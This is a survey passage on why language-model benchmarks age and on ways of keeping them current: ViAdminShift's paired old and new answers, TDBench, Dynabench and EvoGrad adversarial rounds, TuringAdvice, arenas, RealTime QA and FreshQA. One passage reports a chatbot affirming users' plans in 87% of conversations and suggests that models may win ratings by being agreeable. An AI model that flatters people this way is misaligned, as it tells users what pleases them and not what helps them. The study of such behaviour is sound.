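A more recent test, *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), has such a control group. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and merged most of its 10,035 communes and wards into 3,321 larger ones. *ViAdminShift* turns the official conversion tables into 7,995 questions, about 5,000 of which store the old answer as well as the new one. One of these asks which province Hòa Hiệp commune in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu is in. The right answer is now Ho Chi Minh City, and "Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu" counts as outdated rather than simply wrong.

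Other questions concern places that the reform did not change. Seven small models without information about the reform got 73–91% of these right. Where both the province and the commune had changed, they got at most 1% right and gave the old answer 88–95% of the time. The scores on unchanged places are slightly inflated because those questions contain their own answers, but the comparison shows that the reform caused most of the errors on changed places.

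Phan and Nguyen also gave 67 models a smaller set of questions. They counted 20 of them as knowing about the reform because, when the question mentioned it, these models gave only the new province for at least half of the old addresses. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. GPT-5.5 always gave only the old one, even though it had access to the current date. When "as of" and a recent month were added to the question, six models got every answer right.

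A question without a date can make a model look outdated even when it can give the new answer. This makes the results in *When Benchmarks Age* harder to interpret, because a model that answered "China" might have answered "India" if the question had included a date.

Where the date appears also matters. Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. With the date there and reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68–100% of the questions. With the date in the question and reasoning on, 7 of 8 models never gave only the old province.

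Giving a date can also introduce errors. It caused Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to place some unchanged communes in a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy on unchanged communes by about 20 points. A test of only changed facts would not have revealed these errors.

Answers are hard to score as old or new because one answer can name both provinces. On the plain questions, Claude Fable 5.1 mentioned the new province in 86% of its answers, usually after the old one, but gave it alone in only 2%. A person who asks about an old address may also want the old province. When the question used a commune's new name instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

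*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) instead uses paired answers to study what happens when a search gives a model an old document. It counts a failure only if the model answered correctly without the document and incorrectly with it. This rule would have been useful for BoolQ, a reading test in which models are supposed to answer from the passage. But Jiang and colleagues concluded that old passages mislead models, because GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap fell from +4 to −15 points when they supplied BoolQ's passages.

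A test that stores both answers can still go out of date. Between April and September 2026, three Vietnamese provinces became centrally run cities and 22 communes became urban wards, so four of ViAdminShift's questions now have outdated gold answers. Phan and Nguyen label the release with the date its answers describe and plan to build later versions from newer official tables.

### Generating questions from a dated database

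Searching for expired answers in Natural Questions cost only $49.53 for 798 questions, or about six cents each. But someone has to repeat the search whenever the answers may have changed, and check the results. FreshQA and RealTime QA, which test knowledge of current facts, depend on people to keep them up to date.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, propose generating the questions from a database in which every fact has a start date and an end date. Their system, TDBench, works in three steps:

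1. Find a rule that fixes one answer at any given time. For example, a country and an office determine who holds that office.
2. Write a database query with a condition on the dates, such as a presidency that ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019.
3. Have a language model turn the query into an English question, and run the query to get the answer.

For Brazil, the query in the second step returns Michel Temer. When a president leaves office, someone updates one row of the database, and running the queries again corrects every answer that depends on it. GPT-4o, the language model that wrote the questions, translated 91.5% of the queries correctly, so checking is still necessary.

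Eight older models correctly answered questions about current facts from Wikipedia 57% of the time on average. Under a stricter score that also required the right dates, the average fell to 35%.

A generated test is only as current as its database, and the method works only for facts that someone has recorded with dates.

### Facts, word meanings and common sense

One reviewer and the area chair, who summed up the reviews, objected that *When Benchmarks Age* covers only factual questions. The researchers answered that reasoning, mathematics and summarisation "do not show temporal drift". They gave no evidence, and the claim is too broad. Arithmetic stays the same, but a reasoning question can depend on a fact that changes.

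The answer to this invented pronoun-style item changed when India passed China in population: "Anna wanted to visit the world's most populous country, so she applied for a visa to [China/India]." The item looks like a test of everyday reasoning about travel and doesn't ask for a fact, so a search for time-sensitive questions could easily miss it.

Changes in word meaning are harder to deal with than changes in facts. In the question about the most populous country, "India" goes from wrong to right on a particular date. When a fisherman ignores a tourist "because he was trolling", the probability that "he" means the tourist rises over several years and then levels off below 1, because "trolling" can still refer to fishing.

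Adding a date fixes the first item but not the second, because readers in 2026 can still disagree about the fisherman. No official table records when a new sense became common, and a single gold answer can't represent two good readings. To recheck such an item, researchers would have to ask people how they read it, preferably at several dates.

Commonsense tests contain both kinds of item. Do and colleagues found that about 27% of CommonsenseQA items tested knowledge that people can look up. Suppose that between 2% and 20% of those items were time-sensitive, as in the five factual tests, and that a third of the time-sensitive ones had expired. Then between 0.2% and 1.8% of the whole test would be outdated. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, where 56% of items tested such knowledge, the range would be 0.4% to 3.7%. These are rough guesses, and the upper figures are probably too high, because definitions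 and scientific facts seldom change.

The remaining items depend on what nearly everyone takes for granted, which researchers tend to assume doesn't change. Phan and Nguyen's comparison of similar tests includes ChroKnowBench, which takes its supposedly unchanging facts from a collection of commonsense knowledge and a collection of mathematics. "Mountains are high" seems unlikely to change, but what people expect to find in a kitchen or how they expect a friend to get in touch is more likely to. A web search like the one in *When Benchmarks Age* can't easily check such unwritten expectations.

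## Dynabench and EvoGrad: people write new items against current models

People know how others write now and what others take for granted, so they can write up-to-date items without looking anything up. On Dynabench, a website Facebook launched in September 2020, people tried to write items that the best models of the time would get wrong. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), how easily people can fool a model is a better indicator of its quality than its score on a static benchmark.

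### How a round works

The method builds on Adversarial NLI, an inference test that Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had already collected in three rounds. In an inference test, a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each round went as follows:

1. Train a strong model on the inference data collected so far.
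2. Show a writer a passage and one of the three labels. The writer makes up a statement that fits the label but that the model might label differently.
3. Show the writer the model's answer straight away. If the model was right, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones.
4. If the model was wrong, ask two other people to check the item. A third person breaks ties, and the researchers discard items that remain in dispute.
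5. Set aside some of the confirmed errors as a new test set. Add the other items, including those the model got right, to the training data.
6. Train a new model on the larger collection and start again.

One passage is a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The item's writer wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This is definitely correct, but the model labeled it "neither".

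The table shows how often writers fooled the models:

| Round | Model | Model disagreed with writer | Error confirmed by checkers | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 355 seconds |
| 3, all passages | RoBERTa, more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia only | RoBERTa, more training data | 14.8% | 6.9% | 337 seconds |

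The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, so the last row is the fairest comparison with them. Writers needed about 5 items for each confirmed error in the first round and about 14 in the third. Checking also became more important, because the checkers confirmed 62% of the model's apparent errors in the first round but only about half in the third. When a model is hard to fool, people dispute a larger share of the items that seem to fool it.

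Nie and colleagues then tested several models on the confirmed errors from each round. Except in the first row, the models had trained on data from all three rounds:

| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model that the round's writers tried to fool | 0.0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
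| RoBERTa, shown only the statement | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Guessing would score 33%. BERT was bound to score zero in the first round, because the test consisted entirely of items it had got wrong. In later rounds, writers faced one of several versions of RoBERTa, picked at random, so the scores could be above zero.

The last row checks for shortcuts, and the items from the later rounds do poorly on it. In the third round, RoBERTa scored only 1.6 points higher with the passage than without it. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult the items were. It also means that most of the model's gain over guessing came from patterns in the statements, so writing items to fool a model hadn't removed the shortcuts.

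### Dynabench and what became of it

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, extended the method to three more tasks:

| Task | Rounds | Items | Confirmed error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

In the sentiment task, writers try to make a model misjudge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a news report on the launch, describes a review that the model wrongly labelled positive. The review called people who praised a pizza "wonderfully deluded". Kiela and colleagues found that writers produced more varied sentences when they edited a real review than when they started from nothing.

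The 33.2% error rate for inference probably doesn't cover all 170,294 items. About 169,000 of them seem to come from the original three rounds, where the confirmed error rate was 9.5%, so the higher figure may describe only the new fourth round. These rates also don't estimate how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use. A model that misreads one ordinary sentence in a hundred could still have a high error rate on items written by people looking for its weak points.

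Facebook later handed the platform to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its tests of AI hardware. By then, more than 1,800 registered users had contributed over 500,000 items. The platform was later used for other purposes, such as hosting the leaderboards of a contest in training models on small amounts of text, as described in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). MLCommons has since combined Dynabench with DataPerf, a project on the quality of training and test data. The joint group's undated page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, gives a goal of three new Dynabench tasks a year and lists a sustainable source of funding among its remaining needs.

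### EvoGrad: changing pronoun puzzles a word at a time

Sun and Emami (2024), in *EVOGRAD*, brought people and models together to write new pronoun puzzles. They started with 14 sentences, seven from the Winograd Schema Challenge and seven from WinoGrande, that all the models they tested got right. They then expanded the collection in three stages:

1. People changed the sentences one word at a time by replacing, adding or removing words, which produced 182 items.
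2. ChatGPT, prompted to act as an expert annotator, wrote about 100 variations on each starting sentence. This brought the total to 1,414.
3. A program replaced randomly chosen words with synonyms from WordNet, the electronic dictionary that WinoDict also used. The final total was 3,691.

One starting sentence describes pouring water from a bottle into a cup until "___ was full", where the answer is the cup. A person changed the ending to "because ___ was empty", and the answer is still the cup. In ChatGPT's version, someone fills the cup "until ___ was empty", which makes the answer the bottle. After the WordNet step, someone "decanted" water from a "feeding bottle".

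On EvoGrad's website, a contributor edits a sentence, sees how a model such as RoBERTa answers, and submits the edited sentence, which the researchers check by hand. EvoGrad is less strictly adversarial than Dynabench because a new item can join the collection even if the model gets it right. People wrote only about 5% of the final collection.

GPT-3.5 did best of the five models, with 65.0% on the largest version's validation set, while three people averaged 92.8%. Guessing would score about 50%. The GPT-3.5 version dates from June 2023, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has since matched people on WinoGrande, which supplied half of the starting sentences. GPT-3.5's score is therefore too old to show what current models can do, though the WinoGrande result doesn't establish how Claude would do on the altered sentences.

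### Error depth

Sun and Emami also proposed a measure of how far a sentence can move from the original before a model fails. An item's depth is the number of words that differ from the starting sentence. Error depth is the average depth of the items the model got wrong:

error depth = sum of the depths of the wrong answers / number of wrong answers.

In their example, Samantha welcomes Monica, who is being prosecuted, into a church because "___ was a sinful criminal". RoBERTa answered five altered versions:

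| Ending of the altered sentence | Depth | Gold answer | RoBERTa's answer |
|---|---:|---|---|
| a guilty criminal | 1 | Monica | Monica |
| a compassionate person | 2 | Samantha | Samantha |
| a virtuous person | 5 | Samantha | Monica |
| a good-natured woman | 6 | Samantha | Monica |
| a law-abiding person | 5 | Samantha | Monica |

The three errors have depths of 5, 6 and 5, so the error depth is (5 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 5.33. Sun and Emami read a higher number as greater stability. (Some readers might also dispute the gold answer for "a virtuous person", since a church could take Monica in because of her own virtue.)

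The measure has a serious flaw, because it averages the depth of a model's errors and ignores how many there are. Suppose two models each answer 100 items. If one makes 50 errors, all at depth 7, and the other makes a single error at depth 2, their error depths are 7 and 2. The first model looks far more stable, despite making 50 times as many errors.

In the published results for models trained only on WinoGrande, ALBERT had an error depth of 7.67 on the largest version of EvoGrad and RoBERTa had 6.39, so ALBERT looks more stable. But ALBERT scored only 64.6% on WinoGrande, compared with RoBERTa's 76.1%, and it also seems to have made many more errors on EvoGrad. When Sun and Emami counted the kinds of changes in the sentences each model got wrong, they found removed nouns 272 times for ALBERT and 76 times for RoBERTa.

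Error depth also depends on which items are in the test. A model that guesses at random makes errors at every depth, so its error depth is close to the average depth of all the items. GPT-3.5's 7.2 may therefore mostly reflect how heavily the sentences had been altered. Sun and Emami report no error depth for people, although people got about 7% of the items wrong and each of those errors has a depth.

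Accuracy at each depth would be more informative. In the church example, RoBERTa got both items at depths 1 and 2 right and all three at depths 5 and 6 wrong. With enough items, a table of these figures would show where a model starts to fail and how badly.

### Do these items represent anything but one model's faults?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, raise the main objection to this method, which applies even when every item is sound. They argue that collecting items a model fails on is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Parts of the language that the model already handles well tend to disappear from the test, so a later model can score higher just by making different mistakes.

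Suppose models A and B each get 90% of ordinary sentences right, and their errors are unrelated. On a test made only of sentences A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%, although the two models are equally good. A test made only of B's errors would reverse the scores.

The inference results show a milder version of this. RoBERTa beat XLNet by 6 points on the first round's test, which people wrote against BERT. XLNet beat RoBERTa on the tests from the next two rounds, which people wrote against RoBERTa.

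In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the objection with 18 models. Paying people to write items against each model would have been expensive, so they mostly used AFLite, the filter behind WinoGrande, to remove the items that were easy for each one. On one inference test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The ranking changed depending on which model was used for filtering, and all but the weakest models fell several places on the test filtered with them.

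Some of the changes in ranking are probably noise. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. But noise wouldn't consistently push a model down on the test built against it.

The items left after filtering with stronger models were also ones on which the original annotators had disagreed more. Bowman and Dahl give the toy example of whether Ed ate a sandwich if he ate a burrito. Most Americans would say no, but some regulators have said yes. When a test contains many items like this, the ranking of models depends heavily on questions that have no clear answer.

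There is less evidence about items that people wrote. Phang and colleagues trained models on ordinary inference data and tested them on Adversarial NLI. In the second and third rounds, most models scored about chance, and RoBERTa, the model the writers were trying to fool, scored well below chance. The researchers had only two datasets of this kind and did not draw strong conclusions.

Kiela and colleagues conceded much of this in advance and called unnatural data "a real risk". They argued that the worst case matters more than the average one in a system people rely on, and that test makers should add naturally collected items to cover the average. They proposed that writers work against several different models at once to avoid tests aimed at a single model, and the fourth inference round used models of two designs. They also recommended scoring new models on every earlier round and on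 good static tests, perhaps with more weight on recent items.

These remedies would help, but anyone who mixes in ordinary items accepts that adversarial items can't represent the language by themselves. Using several models helps only if future models resemble them, and Kiela and colleagues admit they have no guarantee of this.

Other evidence for the method concerns training. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) ran many small rounds on a limited set of passages, and Phang and colleagues cite it as showing that models trained this way perform better. This doesn't establish that the method makes good tests, because a test has to be representative and training data doesn't. The benefit to training also may not last. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved that when data collection and training simply alternate, progress can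 stall after three rounds, and that disagreement among annotators makes the problem worse.

### Following the language or postponing saturation?

Kiela and colleagues note that words change meaning over time and suggest that Dynabench could help study this. One advantage is that someone writing in 2026 can use a word from 2026. Checkers also judge each item by how they read it now, so a new item starts with a current gold answer. New senses of old words are hard to find by searching, but a writer might think of one.

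But nothing in the procedure ensures that new items reflect changes in the language. Nie and colleagues chose their passages for variety, and some came from a collection published in 2009. Writers earned a bonus for fooling the model, so they used whatever fooled it. In the first round, 38% of a sample of items involved numbers, dates or ages. By the third round, these were less common and other kinds of inference more common, more likely because the model's weaknesses had changed than because English had. Requiring items to fool the model can even keep new language out of the test. If everyone starts using a new word and the model understands it, sentences with that word won't normally become test items.

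EvoGrad is further from current usage than Dynabench. All its items derive from 14 older sentences, and replacing "poured" with "decanted" makes a sentence less like what people write today.

The method is better at postponing saturation, as long as someone keeps running new rounds. Nie and colleagues called their test a "moving post" and wrote that they could always collect another round if it saturated. Yet researchers still use the existing rounds as a fixed test. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* did so in September 2026, and *The ROI of Small Examples* used the third round that November. The items were about seven years old by then, and they can leak or go out of date like any others.

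Cost is one obstacle to new rounds. According to Kiela and colleagues, an item in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for an item in an ordinary inference test. They expected the cost to rise as models improved, but hoped the tests would last long enough to justify it.

Replacing the people with models would make rounds cheaper. In *VAULT* (2025), one language model writes the misleading statements and three others check them. *Agent Island* (2026) has models play games against each other, so the test stays difficult as opponents get stronger. Using models may postpone saturation further, but it gives up the method's main advantage for keeping up with changes in language. A model without access to recent text can't write items with words that appeared after its knowledge cutoff, and a checker with the same gap may reject a correct item that uses one.

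Researchers could use Dynabench to track language change by keeping one model frozen and having new writers try to fool it every year. They would also need to collect ordinary sentences each year, whether or not the model failed on them. If the model's error rate rose on the ordinary sentences, and those sentences were no harder for people, changing language would be a plausible cause. A rise only on the adversarial items could just mean that the writers had become better at fooling the model.

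## TuringAdvice: a test made from the last two weeks of posts

A test can also collect new samples of ordinary writing for each round, whether or not any model fails on them. TuringAdvice, which researchers in Seattle introduced in April 2020, uses requests for advice from the discussion site Reddit. A model reads a recent post from someone with a problem and writes a reply. People then judge whether it is more helpful than the reply Reddit users liked best.

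In *Evaluating Machines by their Real-World Language Use* (2020), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues argued that a fixed dataset inevitably records how people used language in the past. Their example was the Penn Treebank, a collection of news articles from 1989 that researchers still used to test how well programs analyse grammar. They proposed judging models by how well they serve people in the present. If a model orders someone's dinner, for instance, the test is whether that person enjoys the food.

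They didn't measure how much the 1989 articles distort results. Grammar may also be a weak example, since it probably changes more slowly than vocabulary.

### How little a multiple-choice answer requires

Zellers and colleagues also objected to multiple-choice tests for a reason that would apply even if language never changed. Let Y be the right answer to a question and A be whatever a model extracts from the question. The entropy H(Y) is how uncertain the answer is beforehand, and H(Y|A) is how uncertain it remains once A is known. The information that A provides about the answer is the difference between them:

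I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) ≤ H(Y).

The information a model can gain about an answer is limited by how uncertain the answer was to begin with. With two equally likely options, the limit is one bit, the information in a coin toss, and with four it is two bits. In the item about the man who broke his toe, a model needs only enough information to choose the hammer over the hole in the sock. It could get that from one option's mention of a heavy object, without using the details about the man or his foot.

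The argument assumes that an efficient model keeps only as much of the question as it needs to predict the answer. If a shortcut is enough for that, the model may learn only the shortcut.

But the bound doesn't limit how much work finding the answer takes. For example, whether a long proof is valid is a single bit, yet checking it may require following every step. A small set of options therefore makes shortcuts possible but doesn't show that a particular test has them. The argument also applies better to models trained on a test's own labelled examples, as was usual in 2020, than to today's models, which learn mostly by predicting ordinary text.

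A model asked for open-ended advice can give countless replies instead of picking from a small set of options, but the rater still chooses between two replies. Developers now train models on such choices, so a model could learn to write the long, friendly replies that raters like without understanding the problem any better.

### How a round works

1. Go through the 1,000 top-scoring posts on ten forums about relationships, legal problems, technical support and life in general. The posts must be between 36 hours and two weeks old.
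2. Drop posts that contain links, score below 20 points, are very short or very long, or deal with sensitive topics such as abuse and suicide.
3. Find the top-rated reply to each remaining post, skipping any that someone has edited or that refers to other replies.
4. Pick 200 posts at random and have each model write one reply to each.
5. Show paid online workers the post, the human reply and a model's reply, without saying which is which. Three workers choose the more helpful reply, and the majority decides.

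A model's score is the share of posts on which its reply wins, and it passes at 50%. The workers' fees were $1.86 per post for each model, or about $370 for a full round. VentureBeat (2020) reported that future entrants would have to pay these fees.

Posting the models' replies on Reddit and counting votes would have been a more natural test. Zellers and colleagues rejected it because someone with a real problem might follow harmful advice. They did try posting replies labelled as AI-written to some low-risk requests, but moderators banned their account.

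### The scores from 2020

In the round that used posts from 28 October to 7 November 2020, workers preferred the reply from T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, 14.5% of the time. GPT-3 scored 4.0%, the same as a program that retrieved an old reply to a similar post. The comparison favored T5, which had trained on about 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice, whereas GPT-3 had only a prompt that imitated a Reddit page.

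The second-highest-rated human reply scored 41%. A model therefore has to match the most popular reply to pass, which is harder than matching a typical person.

One post came from a worker in New Jersey whose employer had banned eating indoors because of covid. T5's output included a question about whether there was a reason the worker couldn't leave the property, although the worker had already given one in the post. The mistake had nothing to do with the word "covid", which didn't exist when Google announced T5 in October 2019. Many of the other errors that Zellers and colleagues describe are also failures of basic reading, such as confusing who did what.

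The low scores are therefore poor evidence that newer language was the problem. The researchers would have needed to score the same models on older posts too to test this. T5 did better in the autumn than in a February 2020 round, even though the autumn posts were further in time from its training data.

Zellers and colleagues suspected that looser screening of workers had added random error in the autumn. Random choices pull every score towards 50%. If a share e of the verdicts are coin tosses and a model's score would otherwise be s, then

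observed score = (1 − e) × s + e × 50%.

For T5 to rise from 9.0% to 14.5% this way, about 13% of the verdicts would have to be coin tosses. The last column shows what that would have done to the other systems in both rounds:

| System | February | October–November | Expected with 13% coin tosses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 9.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Grover-Mega, 1.5 billion parameters | 4.0% | 4.5% | 10.2% |
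| Retrieved old reply | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.4% |

The weaker systems should have gained more than T5, but they gained less. Careless workers therefore probably don't explain the whole rise, unless they mostly affected close decisions. The posts may have been easier for T5, or, with only 200 posts per round, the difference may well be chance.

### What became of the leaderboard

Rowan Zellers and colleagues planned to keep the test running. Anyone could submit a model, and the team would test it on new posts alongside the best earlier model. In April 2020, Zellers told VentureBeat that a second set of leaderboard results was months away.

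In September 2026, the web page for *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) still showed a leaderboard dated 12 February 2020. The researchers had run all five entries themselves, and the leaderboard didn't include the autumn results from their paper. The test was designed to stay current, but it had stopped after two known rounds.

### Newer comparisons of human and AI advice

The most similar recent study suggests that models would now pass TuringAdvice. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and compared the top-rated reply to each with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching and coaching, and didn't know who had written each reply. On average, they ranked both models' replies above the top-rated human reply.

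Those posts dated from 2022 to 2024, so some may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 20 posts from November 2025, after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. Its replies averaged 5.98 out of 7 for likely effectiveness, compared with 4.73 for the top human replies. However, three of the study's own authors did the rating, and the check covered only one model.

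Raters may also have been responding to length and polish. On 25 of the original posts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top human replies 113. In a second experiment, a model expanded the human replies to an average of 317 words. Raters ranked these first of four edited versions for overall effectiveness, but third when they had to consider the benefit over several months. TuringAdvice raters judge only which reply is more helpful, so the results could depend on how they interpret "helpful".

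Highly rated advice doesn't necessarily have much effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. People rated the chatbot's advice much higher than the human advice, but the three groups' average donations (£25.80, £28.30 and £30.40) did not differ reliably. There is no correct amount to donate, so this doesn't mean the advice was bad.

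The chatbot affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Maier and colleagues also note that Reddit users tend to be argumentative. A model might therefore beat a Reddit reply partly by being more agreeable, which TuringAdvice isn't meant to measure.

### A standard that moves with the language

The posts, human replies and raters in TuringAdvice all come from the same period, so if a phrase has gained a new meaning, people can use it and judge it in that sense. The test has no gold answers that can go out of date. Unlike on a fixed test, a model that nobody updates can score lower as language changes.

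Using new posts also makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers. But anyone rerunning the test today would have to stop models from searching the web, because the winning human reply is already online when the test begins.

The test can still saturate even with fresh posts, because the best models may come to beat the human reply almost every time. In 2020, the researchers disqualified workers who tended to prefer the machine's advice. That was a reasonable check for carelessness when the machines were so poor, but today it could remove raters who judge correctly.

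Scores from different rounds are hard to compare because the posts, human replies and raters all change. Retesting the best earlier model, as Zellers and colleagues planned, provides a link like the shared items in licensing exams. The formula for test items works here too, with the human reply in place of the item:

P(model's reply wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model − human))).

T5's scores of 9.0% in February and 14.5% in the autumn correspond to differences of −2.31 and −1.77, so the human replies were effectively 0.54 easier to beat in the autumn. A new model that scored 30% in the autumn would have a difference of −0.85. Subtracting 0.54 gives −1.39, or a score of 20% in February.

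This correction assumes that T5 was equally good at reading both sets of posts. If newer language had made T5 worse, the correction would count that decline as a change in the human replies and remove the effect the test was meant to capture. A better way to isolate language change would be to compare, in the same round, two versions of a model that differ only in how recent their training data is.

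Even then, 200 posts are too few to detect a modest effect. If 5% of posts depended on a new expression, and a model that normally wins half the time lost on all of those, its score would fall by only 2.5 points. The margin of error on a score near 50% is about 7 points. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take about 1,540 posts and cost roughly $2,900 per model.

The posts are also a narrow sample of how people write. They come from popular threads on ten forums, and the filters remove short questions and some of the most serious problems. The list of forums can go out of date too. According to *Creation and size of advice subreddits*, a history updated in October 2026, 72% of the roughly 36,000 posts on r/WhatShouldIDo date from 2025. A test that still used the 2020 list would leave these posts out.

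### When the human reply may not be human

The comparison with people becomes less meaningful if people use AI to write their replies. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) looked for machine-written text on 51 Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024, counting only long texts that a detector flagged with high confidence. It found little overall, but the share reached 8.5% of comments in one month on a forum for teenagers. Machine-written comments also got about as many votes as human ones, so some could become the top-rated reply.

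Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, found that by 2024–25 the share of AI-written posts had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more on forums for factual advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, than on hobby forums. They found no such difference in replies, but neither of their detectors could reliably recognise replies written by two of the four models they tried. The comparison also can't show how much AI text there is in total.

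The share may have grown since. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. That figure is for the web as a whole, not for Reddit.

The formula for careless raters also gives a rough estimate of how AI-written replies affect scores. Suppose a model beats human replies 80% of the time and replies written by other models half the time. If 10% of the top-rated replies are AI-written, its score falls to 77%. If half are, it falls to 65%, and the model appears to have become worse at giving advice, although only the replies it is compared with have changed.

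### Arenas where users vote between models

Like TuringAdvice, arenas judge models on current requests, but they don't include a human reply. On LMArena, now called Arena, a user types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Users almost never repeat a request exactly, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a collection of 128,287 requests, so new words and topics enter the test as soon as users mention them.

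TuringAdvice paid strangers to judge advice meant for someone else. Arenas come closer to asking the person the answer is meant to help, but their voters choose to take part and may not resemble most people who use AI. Prolific's *HUMAINE* addresses this by recruiting more than 20,000 people from selected demographic groups to compare 27 models.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. The formula is the same as the one above, except that a second language model's reply replaces the human one. The site can also adjust the ratings for style, since voters may prefer an answer for its presentation.

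As with test items, only the difference between two ratings matters. If one model is rated 0.5 higher than another, it should win about 62% of the time. If new language made both models worse by the same amount, the higher-rated model would still win just as often, and the leaderboard would show no change. Comparing some of the models' answers with human-written ones could reveal the decline, but users would have to wait for someone to write them.

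## Question sets replaced on a schedule, and the people who maintain them

TuringAdvice stopped after two known rounds, but other projects have released new questions or answers every week or month for much longer. Most of them test knowledge of facts. Questions about facts are easier to keep current than questions about everyday language because someone else has usually written the answer down.

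### RealTime QA: a weekly news quiz

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *RealTime QA*, describe a test built from news quizzes. It began in June 2022, and each weekly round went as follows:

1. A script collects about 30 multiple-choice questions from the weekly quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. The quizzes also supply the gold answers.
2. The researchers post the questions early on Saturday morning, together with news articles that a Google search finds for each one.
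3. Six baseline systems answer immediately. Anyone else can enter a system until the next set appears a week later.
4. The old questions stay online. Researchers can still test a new system on them, as long as it uses only information that was available during that week.

In the first year, GPT-3, a model now long out of date, got 66.5% of 1,470 questions right with articles from the Google search. It got 44.9% without any articles and 43.9% with articles from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The researchers scored 96.7% on a sample of 300 questions with the help of Google. When GPT-3 had to write its own answers in the first six weeks, 34% of them were wrong because the search had missed the right article, and 13% because GPT-3 had misread what the search found.

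One question from July 2022 asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. Without articles, GPT-3 answered Shinzo Abe. When given the search results, which were all old articles, GPT-3 answered Andrew Cuomo, who had resigned as governor of New York the year before. The answer marked correct was Boris Johnson, who was a head of government, not a head of state, so the test included the quiz writer's mistake.

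Questions about "this week" also go out of date almost immediately. When GPT-3 used Google search to answer them, its accuracy stayed high for about a day after the questions appeared, then fell substantially as Google began to return later articles. Anyone who reuses an old set therefore has to restrict the search to the original week.

A single week's score, based on 30 questions, has a margin of error of about 17 points when the score is near 66%. Pooling a full year of questions reduces the margin to about 2.4 points, but the score is then an average over news of very different ages.

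*REALTIME QA Datasheet*, by Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, reports that three of the researchers did the weekly work themselves and that a fellowship held by one of them paid for it. The project seems to have ended in early 2024. An independent copy of the questions made in May 2024, *relive-qa* by monsoon-nlp, has no weekly set later than 19 January 2024, and a note on its Hugging Face page reads "ended Jan 2024?"

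Stanford AIMS's *RealTime QA*, an archive of models' answers, lists the test as saturated. Any old news quiz is likely to become saturated, because a model trained later has probably read the news it covers.

### FreshQA: old questions with new answers

FreshQA, released in October 2023, has about 600 questions that mostly stay the same, and its makers revise the answers instead. *FreshLLMs (FreshQA)*, a summary of the original paper, lists four kinds of question: those whose answers never change, change slowly or change fast, and those based on a false premise, which test whether a model detects the error.

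On the project's page, FreshLLMs, the makers promise updates "weekly or upon request" and ask users to report outdated answers. They keep every earlier version online under its date. They recommend that people judge the models' answers, but also provide instructions for having a language model do it, in a strict or a relaxed mode.

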